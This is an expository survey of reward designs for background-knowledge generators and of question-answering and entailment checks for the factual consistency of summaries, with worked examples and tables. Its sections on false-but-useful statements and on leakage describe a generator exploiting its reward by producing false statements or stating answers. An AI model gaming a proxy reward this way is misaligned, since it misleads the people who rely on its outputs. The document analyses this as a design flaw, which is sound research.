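Before the second stage, the researchers measured the mean and standard deviation of the imitation model's rewards. They subtracted this mean from every later reward and divided the result by the standard deviation. So if the imitation model's statements helped on average, a statement with no effect received a negative reward.

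### The reward

The simplest reward would be the uplift, the change in the correct answer's probability. Liu and colleagues considered it inadequate because it doesn't register whether the reader's choice has changed. Their own reward starts from a margin, the score of the correct option a* minus the score of the strongest wrong one:

m(k) = S(a* | q, k) − max S(a | q, k), where the maximum runs over the wrong options.

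S is the mean log-probability of an option's tokens, without the minus sign in the printed formula, and k is the statement. The reader chooses correctly when the margin is positive. If m(∅) is the margin without any statement, the reward is

r = ½ [tanh m(k) − tanh m(∅)].

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. It changes quickly near zero and hardly at all far from it, so it acts as a smooth version of the sign function, which is −1 for negative numbers and 1 for positive ones.

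Suppose a statement moves the margin from −0.4 to 0.6. Then tanh 0.6 is 0.537, tanh (−0.4) is −0.380, and half the difference is 0.46. A hard reward that used the sign function would be 1. With two options, the correct answer's probability rises from 0.40 to 0.65, a difference of 0.24. Other movements of the margin show where the three rewards part:

| Margin without → with statement | Rainier's reward | Hard sign | Probability difference, two options |
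|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 → 0.6 | 0.46 | 1 | 0.24 |
| −0.1 → 0.1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.05 |
| −2.0 → −1.0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 1.0 → 2.0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 → −0.4 | −0.46 | −1 | −0.24 |

The hard reward gives full credit for a tiny improvement that changes the answer from wrong to right, but none for real progress on a difficult question if the answer stays wrong. Rainier's reward avoids both extremes and is closer to the probability difference than the formulas suggest. With two options, it equals the probability difference that would result if every S were doubled, so the only difference is that it concentrates more of the reward around the point where the answer changes. With more options, the two rewards also differ because the margin depends only on the strongest wrong option, while the probability depends on all of them.

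The second term of the reward, tanh m(∅), is the same for every statement about a given question, so it can't change which statement earns the most. It stops easy questions from yielding high rewards whatever the generator writes. Under GRPO, which compares several outputs for the same input, this term would cancel out and could be omitted.

Liu and colleagues trained Rainier with five different rewards and averaged the results separately over five datasets it had trained on ("seen") and four it had not ("unseen"). The probability difference gave 60.69% on the seen datasets and 40.91% on the unseen ones, and the tanh reward gave 60.36% and 41.53%. Gaps this small could be due to chance. Using the correct answer's probability without subtracting the starting value gave 59.11% and 40.61%, and the hard sign gave 58.32% and 41.16%.

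The least successful reward was the change in S for the correct option alone, at 58.26% and 39.86%. It ignores the wrong options, so a statement can score well by making every option more probable. In a similar system, the reward should compare the correct option with the wrong ones, though its exact curve seems to matter less.

### How much each stage contributed

For testing, Rainier wrote ten statements per question, and the frozen reader kept its most confident answer, as in generated knowledge prompting. These are the average accuracies on the development questions:

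| Source of the statements | Seen datasets | Unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.07% | 39.59% |
| Rainier, both stages | 60.36% | 41.53% |
| Rainier, imitation only | 57.00% | 40.70% |
| Rainier, reinforcement learning only | 53.68% | 36.83% |
| T5-large with neither stage | 53.29% | 36.72% |
| GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters | 59.54% | 45.00% |

Reinforcement learning failed without the imitation stage, because a model that doesn't yet write meaningful statements rarely produces a helpful one to reinforce. Letting the reader pick its most confident answer from eleven inputs does not raise accuracy by itself. With the poor statements from the model trained with neither stage, accuracy fell below the level without any statements.

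On the seen datasets, imitation added about 1.9 points and reinforcement learning another 3.4. On the unseen datasets, imitation added 1.1 points and reinforcement learning another 0.8. Much of what Rainier learned from the reward apparently applied only to the kinds of questions it had trained on.

Rainier beat GPT-3, a model about 16 times its size, on the seen datasets but lost to it by 3.5 points on the unseen ones. Most of the deficit came from NumerSense (30.0% against 38.0%) and a set of riddles (30.1% against 35.7%). The claim that Rainier's knowledge is better than GPT-3's therefore holds only for the datasets Rainier trained on.

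A generator rewarded by only one reader might also learn tricks that work only on that reader. Liu and colleagues tested Rainier's statements on three UnifiedQA models of other sizes and on Unicorn, a model that other researchers had trained on commonsense questions. The statements raised average accuracy for all of them, including a reader four times as large as Rainier. A trick specific to UnifiedQA-large is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain. But all of these readers derive from T5, so they may share weaknesses that a model from another family would not have.

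### Statements that are false but useful

Three language researchers annotated up to 100 statements per dataset that the reader had relied on, across eight datasets, without knowing each statement's effect. They judged 64% of the statements to be factually correct and 25% false, and could not decide on the other 11%. They considered 58% helpful for answering the question and 24% harmful.

In this sample, 420 of Rainier's statements had corrected the reader's answer and 246 had turned a correct answer into a wrong one, so a net gain in accuracy can hide many new errors. The annotators found 84% of the corrective statements helpful and 62% of the error-causing ones harmful, so a statement's effect on the reader's answer agreed with human judgement more often than not.

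The 666 statements that changed an answer make up at least 83% of the sample. That share is far too high for a random selection, given how little overall accuracy changed. The percentages therefore describe mainly the statements that changed an answer, and Rainier's output as a whole could be more or less truthful.

The reward is computed entirely from the reader's scores for the options, so it is unsurprising that a quarter of the statements are false. Suppose the question is how bats find insects in the dark, the correct option is "by echoes", and the reader's margin starts at −0.4. The true statement "Many bats hunt at night" might raise the margin to −0.3 and receive a reward of 0.04. The false statement "Bats hunt with radar" might raise it to 0.6, because radar also works by reflection, and receive a reward of 0.46. Training then makes the false statement more likely to be generated.

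The KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because it keeps Rainier close to a model that learned from GPT-3's unchecked statements, which favours text that sounds like knowledge. The false claim also doesn't reduce the reward on other questions, because the reader uses each statement only for the question that prompted it. Developers who want true statements could test each one on a second question where the error would lead the reader to answer incorrectly, such as whether bats emit radio waves. They could also add a separate check of factual accuracy to the reward.

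In their human evaluation of generated knowledge prompting, Liu and colleagues examined statements that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Of those that annotators also judged harmful, 86% were false. Removing false statements would therefore probably have prevented many of the errors, but it would also have removed some statements that led the question-answering model to the right option.

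### Leakage

A statement can also receive a high reward because it states the answer. Rainier's input includes the options as well as the question, and its reward depends on which option is correct, so it can learn to answer the question and put the answer in its statement. One question asked whether a heavy cart will accelerate slowly or quickly compared with a light one, and Rainier wrote "The heavy cart will accelerate slower than the light one". If the reader merely copies such answers, a rise in its accuracy shows that the generator can answer questions, but not that it can supply reasons.

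In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) developed a measure for evaluating the explanations a model gives for its own outputs. A second model, the simulator, had to predict each output. A good explanation should make the output easier to predict, but so would an explanation that just repeats the output. To separate the two, they ran the simulator on each input with the explanation, on the input alone, and on the explanation alone. They counted an explanation as leaking if the simulator could predict the output from the explanation alone.

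The same procedure works for background knowledge if the correct answer takes the place of the model's output and the reader takes the place of the simulator. The reader's third run then gets the statement and the options but not the question. Within each group, the gain is the average of

(1 if correct with the statement, else 0) − (1 if correct without it, else 0).

The leakage-adjusted score is the plain average of the two groups' gains, whatever their sizes:

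LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁), where LAS₀ is the gain in the non-leaking group and LAS₁ the gain in the leaking group.

Suppose a generator writes statements for 100 questions, and 80 of the statements leak:

| Group | Questions | Correct without statement | Correct with statement | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 50 | 74 | +30 points |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 12 | 10 | −10 points |
| All | 100 | 62 | 84 | +22 points |

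The ordinary gain is 22 points, but the adjusted score is (30 − 10) / 2 = 10. The group figures are more informative than either number because they show that this generator's statements did slight harm when they didn't reveal the answer. Leakage still affects the adjusted score, since the leaking group gets half the weight. The adjustment also makes the score sensitive to a few cases when one group is small. In this example, one more correct answer would raise LAS by 2.5 points in the non-leaking group but by only 0.6 in the leaking group.

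Hase and colleagues found that adjusting for leakage can reverse a ranking. On CommonsenseQA, the simulator predicted 92.3% of outputs correctly when given explanations from one of their models, and 90.1% when given explanations written by people. After adjustment, the model's explanations scored −1.3 and the people's scored 14.7. The model's explanations had helped the simulator mainly because they revealed its outputs. But an explanation can state the answer and still add a reason. About 85% of people's explanations on this dataset leaked too, so Hase and colleagues do not treat leakage as a defect in itself.

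The measure depends on how well the simulator detects leaks. Three of the researchers took the simulator's place for 600 examples and found 428 leaking explanations. The simulator had missed 87 of these, which made up about 41% of the explanations it classed as non-leaking. It can also mistake a harmless statement for a leak, because a guess among five options is right a fifth of the time. Running the statement-only test several times with shuffled options would reduce that error.

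Crowdworkers' ratings of the explanations showed no clear relation to the adjusted score, so human ratings can't easily replace it. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer. People seem to like explanations that state the answer, so a builder who asks raters to judge overall quality may end up rewarding leakage.

Hase and colleagues also put the penalty directly into a training reward:

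r = α p(ŷ | x, e) − (1 − α) p(ŷ | e),

where x is the input, e the explanation, ŷ the output to predict, and α sets the balance between the two terms. With α at 0.5, an explanation that gives the simulator a probability of 0.95 with the input and 0.90 without it earns only 0.025. One that gives 0.85 and 0.30 earns 0.275, although it leads to a less certain prediction.

Training produced modest results. A method that passes approximate gradients through the text reduced leakage on CommonsenseQA from 85.6% to 75.2% for one model, but only one of four changes in the adjusted score was statistically significant. Training with reinforcement learning was unstable. The idea is well supported as a way of measuring leakage, but these experiments don't show that it is a reliable reward.

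### Letting the reader learn as well

Rainier's reader was not trained to make better use of the statements it received. *Crystal* (Liu, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2023) removed that restriction by using one T5 model to write a statement for a question, then read the two together and output the letter of an option. The reward for the statement has the same tanh form as Rainier's, but the scores come from Crystal itself.

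Training alternates between PPO steps, which improve the statements using a reward based on the answers, and supervised steps, which teach Crystal to answer correctly from its own statements. The only frozen model left is a copy of the starting model, used for the KL penalty. Sharing the parameters saves computing time. A training step for the 0.77-billion-parameter version took 7.0 seconds, compared with 11.0 for Rainier.

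Crystal compares Rainier with a T5 model of the same size that was trained to answer questions from the same datasets directly, without statements. This model averaged 67.3% on the five seen datasets, compared with 60.4% for Rainier and its frozen reader. The correct answers used to compute Rainier's reward therefore produced higher accuracy when used as ordinary training data. This doesn't prove that Rainier worked by leaking learned answers through its statements, but it makes higher accuracy alone a weak reason to train a knowledge generator. Better reasons are that people can inspect the statements and other question-answering models can use them.

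Crystal outperformed direct training. On ten seen datasets, it averaged 66.7% accuracy against the direct model's 65.1% at 0.77 billion parameters, and 84.6% against 82.5% at 11 billion. On fifteen unseen datasets, its advantage was 2.0 to 4.3 points, depending on model size. Most of the improvement came from the first stage, in which Crystal imitated GPT-3's statements and learned to answer with them. Training on the reward with reinforcement learning added only 0.5 to 0.6 points on the seen datasets.

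Three experts also examined 100 of Crystal's statements and its answers. In 34% of cases, the statement supported the answer in a way that required some reasoning, and in 19% it trivially paraphrased the question and answer. Most of the rest were on topic but did not support any answer, or only repeated the question. Crystal's answer also sometimes failed to follow from a good statement. For example, it generated the statement that an anemometer measures wind speed and direction, but answered that the instrument measures air pressure.

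Crystal does not freeze its reader, so the reward can rise because the reader has changed, even if the statements are no better. Measuring the quality of the statements would require giving them to a separate frozen reader and comparing its accuracy with and without them.

### Later work with fixed readers

Other researchers used a fixed reader to compare sources of knowledge. Cao and Jiang (2024), in *Knowledge Generation for Zero-shot Knowledge-based VQA*, applied the untrained procedure to questions about pictures that require outside knowledge. A captioning model described each picture, a language model wrote background statements, and a text-only reader answered from the caption and the statements. With a 3-billion-parameter UnifiedQA as the reader, accuracy on the dataset OK-VQA was 39.6% without statements, 42.1% with statements from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and 44.5% with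 statements from GPT-3. Because the reader, captions and questions stayed the same, the differences in accuracy can be attributed to the statements.

In the same experiments, the uplift again depended on the reader. GPT-3's statements added 7.4 points for the 0.7-billion-parameter UnifiedQA but only 1.7 for the 11-billion-parameter one. The gain did not shrink with size for OPT, another family of language models, where it was 4.0 points at 6.7 billion parameters and 4.5 at 30 billion.

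Some of the newer methods score passages from a search system instead of generated statements. Hsu and colleagues describe two of them. GainRAG (2025) trains the search system on how much a passage helps a model predict the reference answer, which is close to Rainier's idea. IGP (2026) does without a reference answer and scores a passage p by how much it reduces the reader's uncertainty:

gain(p) = H(q) − H(q, p),

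where H(q) is the average entropy of the answer's tokens without a passage and H(q, p) is the same quantity with it. The first term is the same for every passage, so choosing the largest gain amounts to choosing the most confident answer. This brings back the weakness of the highest-confidence rule in the penguin example. In a case that Hsu and colleagues show, the reader's entropy was 0.0013 with a misleading passage and 0.0021 with one that supported the correct answer, so the rule chose the wrong answer.

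Better search doesn't solve this problem. Between 20% and 35% of the ten highest-ranked passages were misleading, depending on the search system, and adding a second model to re-rank the passages raised that share. Re-ranking models favour passages that closely match the question, and misleading passages can match it closely too.

LODESTAR (Hsu et al., 2026) trains an instruction string to adjust the reader's confidence directly. The reward is the reader's average entropy on misleading passages minus its average on supporting ones, compared with the same difference without the string. In the example above, the trained string raised the entropy to 0.0121 for the misleading passage but only to 0.0039 for the supporting one, so the most confident answer was now the correct one.

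Like Rainier's reward, this one is a before-and-after difference computed from a frozen reader, but it also uses judgments from two other language models, which Rainier's did not. A passage counted as misleading only if both models agreed that it was, and as supporting if the reader's answer from it matched a reference answer. These labels are needed only during training, and afterwards the reader chooses among its answers without them.

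## Checking generated text by asking questions of it

A summary has a source, which most background knowledge lacks, so an evaluator can ask the same questions of both texts and compare the answers, as in the earthquake example. Researchers built several versions of this check between 2019 and 2021. Later studies compared them with entailment models, which judge directly whether one text follows from another, and tested whether the questions point to the actual mistakes.

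### The procedure

Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022), in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, describe the steps that most versions share:

1. Pick answer spans in the generated text, usually its names and noun phrases.
2. Give the text and one span at a time to a question-writing model, which produces a question that the span should answer.
3. Have the QA model answer each question from the generated text, and discard the question if the answer doesn't match the span.
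4. Have the QA model answer the remaining questions from the source.
5. Compare each of these answers with its span, for instance by token F1.
6. Average the results.

The score is therefore

score = (1 / n) Σ sim(A(qᵢ, D), aᵢ), where the sum runs over the n questions left after step 3.

D is the source, aᵢ is a span, qᵢ is its question, A is the QA model's answer, and sim is the measure used to compare answers.

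Suppose a newspaper reports (the example is invented): "The Harbour Bridge closed on 3 March after engineers found cracks in two cables. Repairs will cost £4 million. Ferries will carry passengers until the bridge reopens in June." A model summarizes this as "The Harbour Bridge closed on 8 March after engineers found cracks in two cables. Ferries will carry passengers until the bridge reopens in June." The date is wrong and the cost is missing. Five spans from the summary give these results:

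| Span in the summary | Question | Answer from the report | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Harbour Bridge | What closed? | The Harbour Bridge | 1 |
| 8 March | When did the bridge close? | 3 March | 0.5 |
| engineers | Who found the cracks? | engineers | 1 |
| Ferries | What will carry passengers? | Ferries | 1 |
| June | When will the bridge reopen? | June | 1 |

The second question exposes the wrong date, although F1 gives the answer half credit for the word "March". The summary scores 0.90. The missing cost doesn't affect the score, because all the questions are written from the summary.

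To find the omission, the evaluator has to write questions from the report and answer them from the summary. The report yields the same five questions and a sixth, "How much will repairs cost?", which the summary doesn't answer. If every answerable question counts as 1, the summary scores 5/6, or 0.83. This score ignores the wrong date, since the summary does give a date. Comparing the answers as well would reveal the error, but would still miss an invented claim about something the report doesn't mention, such as an injured cyclist.

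### Where the questions come from

An early version called APES takes its questions from a human-written reference summary. *Question Answering as an Automatic Evaluation Metric for News Article Summarization* (Eyal, Baumel and Elhadad, 2019) blanked out each name in the reference and had a frozen QA model fill the blanks from the generated summary. The score is the percentage of blanks filled correctly. It measures how much of the reference's content the summary covers, so it doesn't penalize a false addition unless that addition causes the QA model to answer wrongly. The reference summaries scored only 85.5%, so the QA model failed on about one in seven questions even when the text contained the answer.

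Eyal and colleagues compared APES with human scores from a 2011 evaluation campaign. They used only the 204 documents about investigations and trials, because summaries on the other topics contained too few names. APES had a Pearson correlation of 0.608 with a human count of the content each summary conveyed, where 1 is perfect linear agreement and 0 is none. The best version of ROUGE, which counts words and phrases shared with reference summaries, reached 0.599. For ratings of overall quality, the correlations were 0.576 for APES and 0.541 for ROUGE. The researchers acknowledge that statistical significance is hard to show on so little data.

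APES appears more reliable for ranking systems than for scoring individual summaries. Deutsch, Bedrax-Weiss and Roth (2020), in *Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality*, found correlations of 0.58 to 0.73 between systems' average scores and human scores on one dataset, but only 0.07 to 0.10 for individual summaries. They suspect that averaging over many questions cancels the QA model's errors. A training reward depends on individual summaries, so the lower figures apply to that use.

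QAGS and FEQA write their questions from the generated text and need no reference. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, tested QAGS on 235 summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles and 239 from XSum, a dataset of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Three crowdworkers judged whether each summary sentence agreed with the article, and a summary's human score was the share of its sentences that the majority accepted. On the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, QAGS correlated with the human scores at 0.545, compared with 0.297 for the best word-overlap measure.

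On XSum, QAGS had a correlation of 0.175 with human scores, compared with 0.132 for the best alternative. A correlation of 0.175 accounts for only about 3% of the variation. XSum summaries reword their articles heavily, which makes matching phrases harder, and the crowdworkers agreed less about these summaries. The researchers had to put the reference summary back at the top of each XSum article, because without it the articles often lacked facts such as first names.

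Durmus, He and Diab (2020), in *FEQA*, found the same difference between the datasets when they collected judgments of faithfulness, meaning agreement with the source. They sampled 200 meaningful sentences from each system, excluding any copied from the article. On average, 64% to 95% of annotators called a sentence from the CNN and Daily Mail systems faithful, depending on the system, compared with 39% to 61% for the XSum systems. They report that FEQA was the only automatic measure in their comparison that correlated with human judgments on XSum. Checks are most useful on text of this kind because it contains more errors, but they are also least accurate on it.

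QuestEval asks questions in both directions. Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, call the score for questions from the summary precision, and compute it with F1 as in the table above. Their recall score uses questions from the source and weights them by importance:

recall = Σ W(q, D) × [1 − P(no answer | S, q)] / Σ W(q, D), where both sums run over the questions written from D.

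S is the summary, and P(no answer | S, q) is the QA model's probability that S doesn't answer question q. W(q, D) is the importance of the question, as predicted by a separate model trained on pairs of articles and human-written summaries. In the training data, a question counts as important if the human summary answers it.

Suppose the five bridge questions that can be answered from the summary have weights of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, which add up to 3.2. If the question about the cost has a weight of 0.8, recall is 3.2/4.0 = 0.80. If its weight is only 0.2, recall is 3.2/3.4 = 0.94, because leaving out a minor fact lowers recall only slightly.

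The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Scialom and colleagues tested it on SummEval, for which three experts rated summaries from 16 systems. These are the correlations with two of the ratings:

| Questions | Consistency with the source | Relevance of the content |
|---|---|---|
| From the summary only | 0.465 | 0.222 |
| From the source only | 0.305 | 0.376 |
| Both, equal weights | 0.437 | 0.375 |
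| Both, learned weights | 0.420 | 0.392 |

Adding questions from the source made the score a worse measure of consistency. The same happened on the XSum summaries from the QAGS study, where precision alone correlated at 0.327 and the full score at 0.290. Someone checking a summary's consistency should therefore keep the two scores separate. Combining them also hides whether a fault is an error or an omission, as in the bridge summary's combined score of 0.87 with equal weights.

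### Where errors enter

A question-based check chains several models together, and each can fail. Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *QAFactEval*, looked for the best combination and then changed one component at a time. They used SummaC, a collection of six datasets in which people labelled summaries as consistent or inconsistent. The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on consistent summaries and the accuracy on inconsistent ones, for which guessing gives 50%. These results come from the validation data on which they chose the components:

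| Change to the best combination | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 77.5% |
| Only names as answer spans, instead of noun phrases | 66.4% |
| Smaller question writer trained on SQuAD | 67.0% |
| Weakest of the QA models | 75.7% |
| Token F1 instead of a learned comparison of answers | 71.7% |
| Exact match instead of a learned comparison | 68.4% |
| No filtering of bad questions | 73.8% |
| No zero score for unanswerable questions | 72.1% |
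| Neither filtering nor zero scores | 67.4% |

Using only names as spans probably did badly because the summaries contained only three names on average, so most of their content went unchecked. The best question generator produced long questions, about 17 tokens compared with 10 for the others, that copied much of the summary's wording. Some read awkwardly, but the added wording gave the QA model more context for finding the right passage.

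The choice of QA model mattered least, and Wang and colleagues found something similar. They varied the components of QAGS and obtained these correlations with human judgments:

| Version of QAGS | CNN and Daily Mail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with 20 questions | 0.545 | 0.175 |
| Weaker QA model (SQuAD 2.0 F1 of 76.0 instead of 81.6) | 0.552 | 0.207 |
| Stronger QA model (F1 of 84.4) | 0.514 | 0.181 |
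| Weaker question writer | 0.501 | 0.199 |
| Weakest question writer | 0.479 | 0.164 |
| 5 questions | 0.416 | 0.156 |
| 10 questions | 0.412 | 0.155 |
| 50 questions | 0.579 | 0.177 |

With 235 summaries, a correlation near 0.55 has a standard error of roughly 0.05, so the differences between the QA models may be due to chance. Increasing the number of questions from 10 to 20 produced a larger gain, but going from 20 to 50 added little. On XSum, the number of questions hardly mattered. XSum summaries are one sentence long and contain few answer spans, and Wang and colleagues often saw several rewordings of the same question.

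The QA models still made many mistakes when answering from the article. Wang and colleagues checked 400 questions about XSum summaries by hand and found that the model answered 32.5% wrongly from the article, but only 1.75% wrongly from the summary. An article is much longer than a one-sentence summary and contains more possible wrong answers. All three QA models were versions of BERT trained on SQuAD 2.0, and scoring a few points higher on that test apparently didn't help with this problem. Anyone building such a check should test the QA model on questions about real sources of the length it will be used on.

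In the same examination, 8.75% of the questions were nonsensical, and another 3% made sense but had no answer in the summary they came from. Step 3 should remove both kinds. A further 8.25% had no answer in the article, usually because the question repeated something invented in the summary. Step 3 must keep these questions, because a missing answer in the article is evidence of an invented claim.

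QAFactEval scores a question 0 whenever the QA model finds no answer in the source. Without this rule, the model's best guess may match the summary's answer by accident if the same phrase occurs elsewhere in the source. But the rule also lowers a correct summary's score when the model misses an answer that is in the source. Fabbri and colleagues give the example of an article about the last tour of the band Twisted Sister. The summary correctly states that the band will perform two shows. When asked who will perform them, the QA model found no answer in the article, so the question scored 0. The model's best guess, "Twisted Sister", would have scored 0.80.

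Comparing the answers also introduces errors. In 8% of the cases Wang and colleagues examined, both answers were right but shared too few words to count as a match under F1, as with "PRC" and "China".

*Q²* (Honovich, Choshen and colleagues, 2021) replaced F1 with an entailment model, which judges whether the answer from the generated text follows from the answer from the source. Such a model can reject "8 March" when the source has "3 March", while F1 gives half credit. The researchers designed Q² for dialogue systems that are supposed to base their replies on a given passage. Three of them labelled 1,088 such replies as consistent or inconsistent, with one person judging each reply. On these and two other datasets, Q² correlated better with human judgments than the measures they compared it with. QAFactEval instead uses a model trained on human ratings of answer pairs. This method also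 applies to grading answers against a reference.

### Locating the error

Each question concerns one span, so a low score for a question might seem to show where the mistake is. Kamoi and colleagues tested this on summaries in which people had marked the wrong words. They compared QuestEval and QAFactEval with a simple word match, which flags a noun, number, adjective or pronoun if it doesn't occur in the source. The F1 in this table combines the share of flagged spans that are wrong with the share of wrong spans that the method flags:

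| Method | 46 XSum summaries | 150 CNN and Daily Mail summaries | 150 other XSum summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word match | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| Entailment model for pairs of words | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| QuestEval | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| QAFactEval | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.49 |

The word match beat both question-based methods on every set, and every difference was statistically significant except the one with QAFactEval on the smallest set. The comparison gives the question-based methods an advantage because it includes only spans that both of them evaluated. QAFactEval's filtering step discards about 30% of the names and noun phrases. About a quarter of the wrong words fall outside names and noun phrases, such as verbs and prepositions, and neither question-based method checks these.

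Much of the difficulty comes from questions that repeat a mistake in the summary. If the question writer turns the first sentence of the bridge summary into "What closed on 8 March?", the correct answer from the report is that nothing did. "The Harbour Bridge" then scores 0, although that part of the summary is right. If the question about the engineers also contains the wrong date, "engineers" scores 0 too, and the summary's average falls from 0.90 to 0.50. The lower average makes the error easier to detect but harder to locate. The word match would flag only the "8", but it would miss a mistake made from the report's own words, such as a closure "in June".

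Such inherited errors are common. In the second XSum set, 93% of QAFactEval's questions about faulty summaries repeated a claim that the source didn't support, as did 45% of QuestEval's shorter questions. On the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, QAFactEval accepted 92.8% of the accurate spans when their questions contained no error, but only 65.4% when the questions repeated an unsupported claim. Inherited errors don't account for every wrongly rejected span, because on the smallest set QuestEval accepted only 15.5% of the accurate spans even when the questions had no such errors.

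Shorter questions inherit fewer errors but can be ambiguous. In one of Kamoi and colleagues' examples, a summary mentions heavy rain in Cambridgeshire, while the article mentions rain in several counties. The QA model may answer "Where was there heavy rain?" with "Norfolk and Lincolnshire", and the check then flags "Cambridgeshire" as an error.

The researchers also wrote 2,186 questions of different lengths by hand to test whether better question writing would solve the problem. The short, medium and long questions all located errors no better than QAFactEval's automatic ones. Choosing the best question for each span helped, but this requires knowing in advance which spans are wrong. Kamoi and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the method itself and recommend entailment models. They add that a question containing nearly the whole sentence is already a weak form of entailment test.

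Supporters of question-based checks value them partly because people can inspect the questions and answers. Huang and colleagues and Fabbri and colleagues both consider such checks easier to interpret than entailment models. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a summary of a knife attack gets the attacker's first name and the location wrong. A reader can easily see both errors in the answers, which are "Usman Khan" and "Fishmongers' Hall" from the source text but "Faisal Khan" and "Cambridge University building" from the summary.

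This advantage is compatible with Kamoi and colleagues' results, which concern automatic labels. A person who reads "What closed on 8 March?" next to "no answer" can look up the date and find the mistake. A program that corrects every span with a low score would change the name of the bridge. Other methods can also locate errors. The entailment model in the table judges each grammatical link between two words separately, and it located errors better than either question-based method on all three sets. But it had an advantage on XSum because its developers had trained it on other XSum summaries with human labels.

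### Questions compared with entailment models

An entailment model takes the source as its premise and the generated text as its hypothesis, and returns the probability that the hypothesis follows from the premise. It doesn't require selecting spans, generating questions or comparing answers. Early results conflicted on whether entailment or question answering works better, partly because studies used different datasets and models.

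On the SummaC test data, QAFactEval reached a balanced accuracy of 77.8%, compared with 75.7% for the best entailment model and 68.2% for QuestEval. The gap between the two question-based checks is much larger than QAFactEval's lead over entailment, so a comparison that includes only one question-based check is weak evidence about the approach as a whole. Fabbri and colleagues also trained a small network to combine QAFactEval with an entailment score, using a few hundred labelled examples from each dataset, or about 1,300 at most. The combination reached 79.5%, a statistically significant improvement over the best earlier method.

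*TRUE* covers a wider range of text: 11 datasets of summaries, dialogue replies, paraphrases and claims to be verified. Its measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen consistent text scores higher than a randomly chosen inconsistent one. Guessing gives 50%. Two of the datasets overlap with the training data of one method, so the averages cover the other nine:

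| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Entailment model with 11 billion parameters | 81.5% |
| SummaC's entailment method, sentence by sentence | 81.4% |
| Q², rebuilt with 11-billion-parameter models | 80.7% |
| QuestEval | 71.4% |
| Token F1 between text and source | 63.8% |
| Average of the first three methods | 86.0% |

The leading methods have similar average scores, but which one scores higher depends on the dataset. On the XSum summaries from the QAGS study, the large entailment model scored 83.8% and Q² 70.9%. On one set of dialogue replies, Q² scored 86.1% and the entailment model 77.7%. Q² was significantly better than every other method on three datasets, and the large entailment model was on three others. Q² may outscore QuestEval partly because it uses larger models, since a smaller version of the entailment model scored 4.7 points lower than the large one.

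Averaging the three methods' scores beat the best single method by 4.5 points. The researchers conclude that questions and entailment complement each other. But the average combines two entailment methods with one question-based method, so the gain can't be credited to the questions alone. Among the cases that the average got right and at least one method got wrong, exactly one method was wrong about 85% of the time. Any three reasonably accurate methods that make different mistakes could produce some of that gain.

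TRUE also identifies a weakness of averaging over questions. If a long text contains one small error, most questions still get matching answers and the text scores well. It suggests using the lowest score instead of the average, though this rejects more texts that are consistent. For the bridge summary in the first table, this change would lower the score from 0.90 to 0.5. For the Twisted Sister summary, a single false refusal would reduce the whole score to zero.

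In *Just ClozE!*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) compared the same kinds of methods on six sets of human judgments and timed each one. Their correlations with those judgments average 0.54 for QAFactEval, 0.41 for QuestEval, 0.38 for FEQA and 0.41 for SummaC's entailment method. The paper prints slightly higher averages for the three question-based checks, which do not match its own columns. Four of the six sets overlap with the data that Fabbri and colleagues used to tune QAFactEval. On the other two, QAFactEval still beat the best entailment model, by 0.07 and 0.05. In Fabbri and colleagues' measurements on those two sets, the lead was 0.02 on one and zero on the other.

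The difference in speed was much clearer. QAFactEval needed 1.96 seconds per summary and QuestEval 4.37, while SummaC's entailment method needed 0.19. Scoring 100,000 summaries during training would therefore take about 54 hours with QAFactEval and about five with SummaC. Li and colleagues' own method blanks out a span in the summary and has a model fill the gap from the source, which saves time because no questions have to be generated. It took 0.23 seconds or less and averaged about 0.40. But the rest of the summary stays around the blank, so any other mistake in it can mislead the model, just as an error inherited by a question can.

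### Use in 2025 and 2026

Some recent systems still use questions to measure what a text covers, as *Less Is More* does for summaries and CapRL++ does for image captions. This resembles APES with a more capable reader. Because the questions don't come from the text being scored, they aren't affected by its errors, but an invented detail goes undetected if no question covers it. ConTra instead uses its frozen judge to check agreement with the source.

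A builder can now also give a general language model the source and the generated text and ask which claims the source doesn't support. The model does the job of an entailment model and can also list the errors, so question-based checks lose part of their advantage for people who want to inspect the result. This approach also avoids the errors introduced by writing questions and comparing short answers. The model can still miss errors or report false ones, so its list needs to be tested against human annotations, as Kamoi and colleagues did with QuestEval and QAFactEval.

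Comparisons from 2021 and 2022 found a benefit from adding questions to an entailment score. None of them used a current language model as the judge, so they don't show that questions would still improve on one. A builder who already has such a judge can test this on a few hundred human-labelled texts by computing the AUC of the judge alone, the question-based check alone, and the average of their scores. The control is the average of two runs of the judge with differently worded prompts. If the combination with questions does no better than this control, any gain comes from averaging, and the extra models are not worth running.

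## Grading free-form answers against a reference

Token overlap can misjudge an answer in either direction, as it did with "south of Lucca" and "PRC". Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, give more examples from SQuAD:

| Subject of the question | Reference | Answer | F1 | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
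| Whose army liberated Warsaw | Napoleon's | Napoleon | 0 | Yes |
| Whether Tesla graduated | no | He never graduated from the university | 0 | Yes |
| Expected rise in sea level | 50–140 cm | 0.5–1.4 m | 0 | Yes |
| Which teachers retire most | secondary school teachers | secondary school | 0.80 | Yes |
| Californian weather, apart from sunny days | infrequent rain | rain | 0.67 | No |
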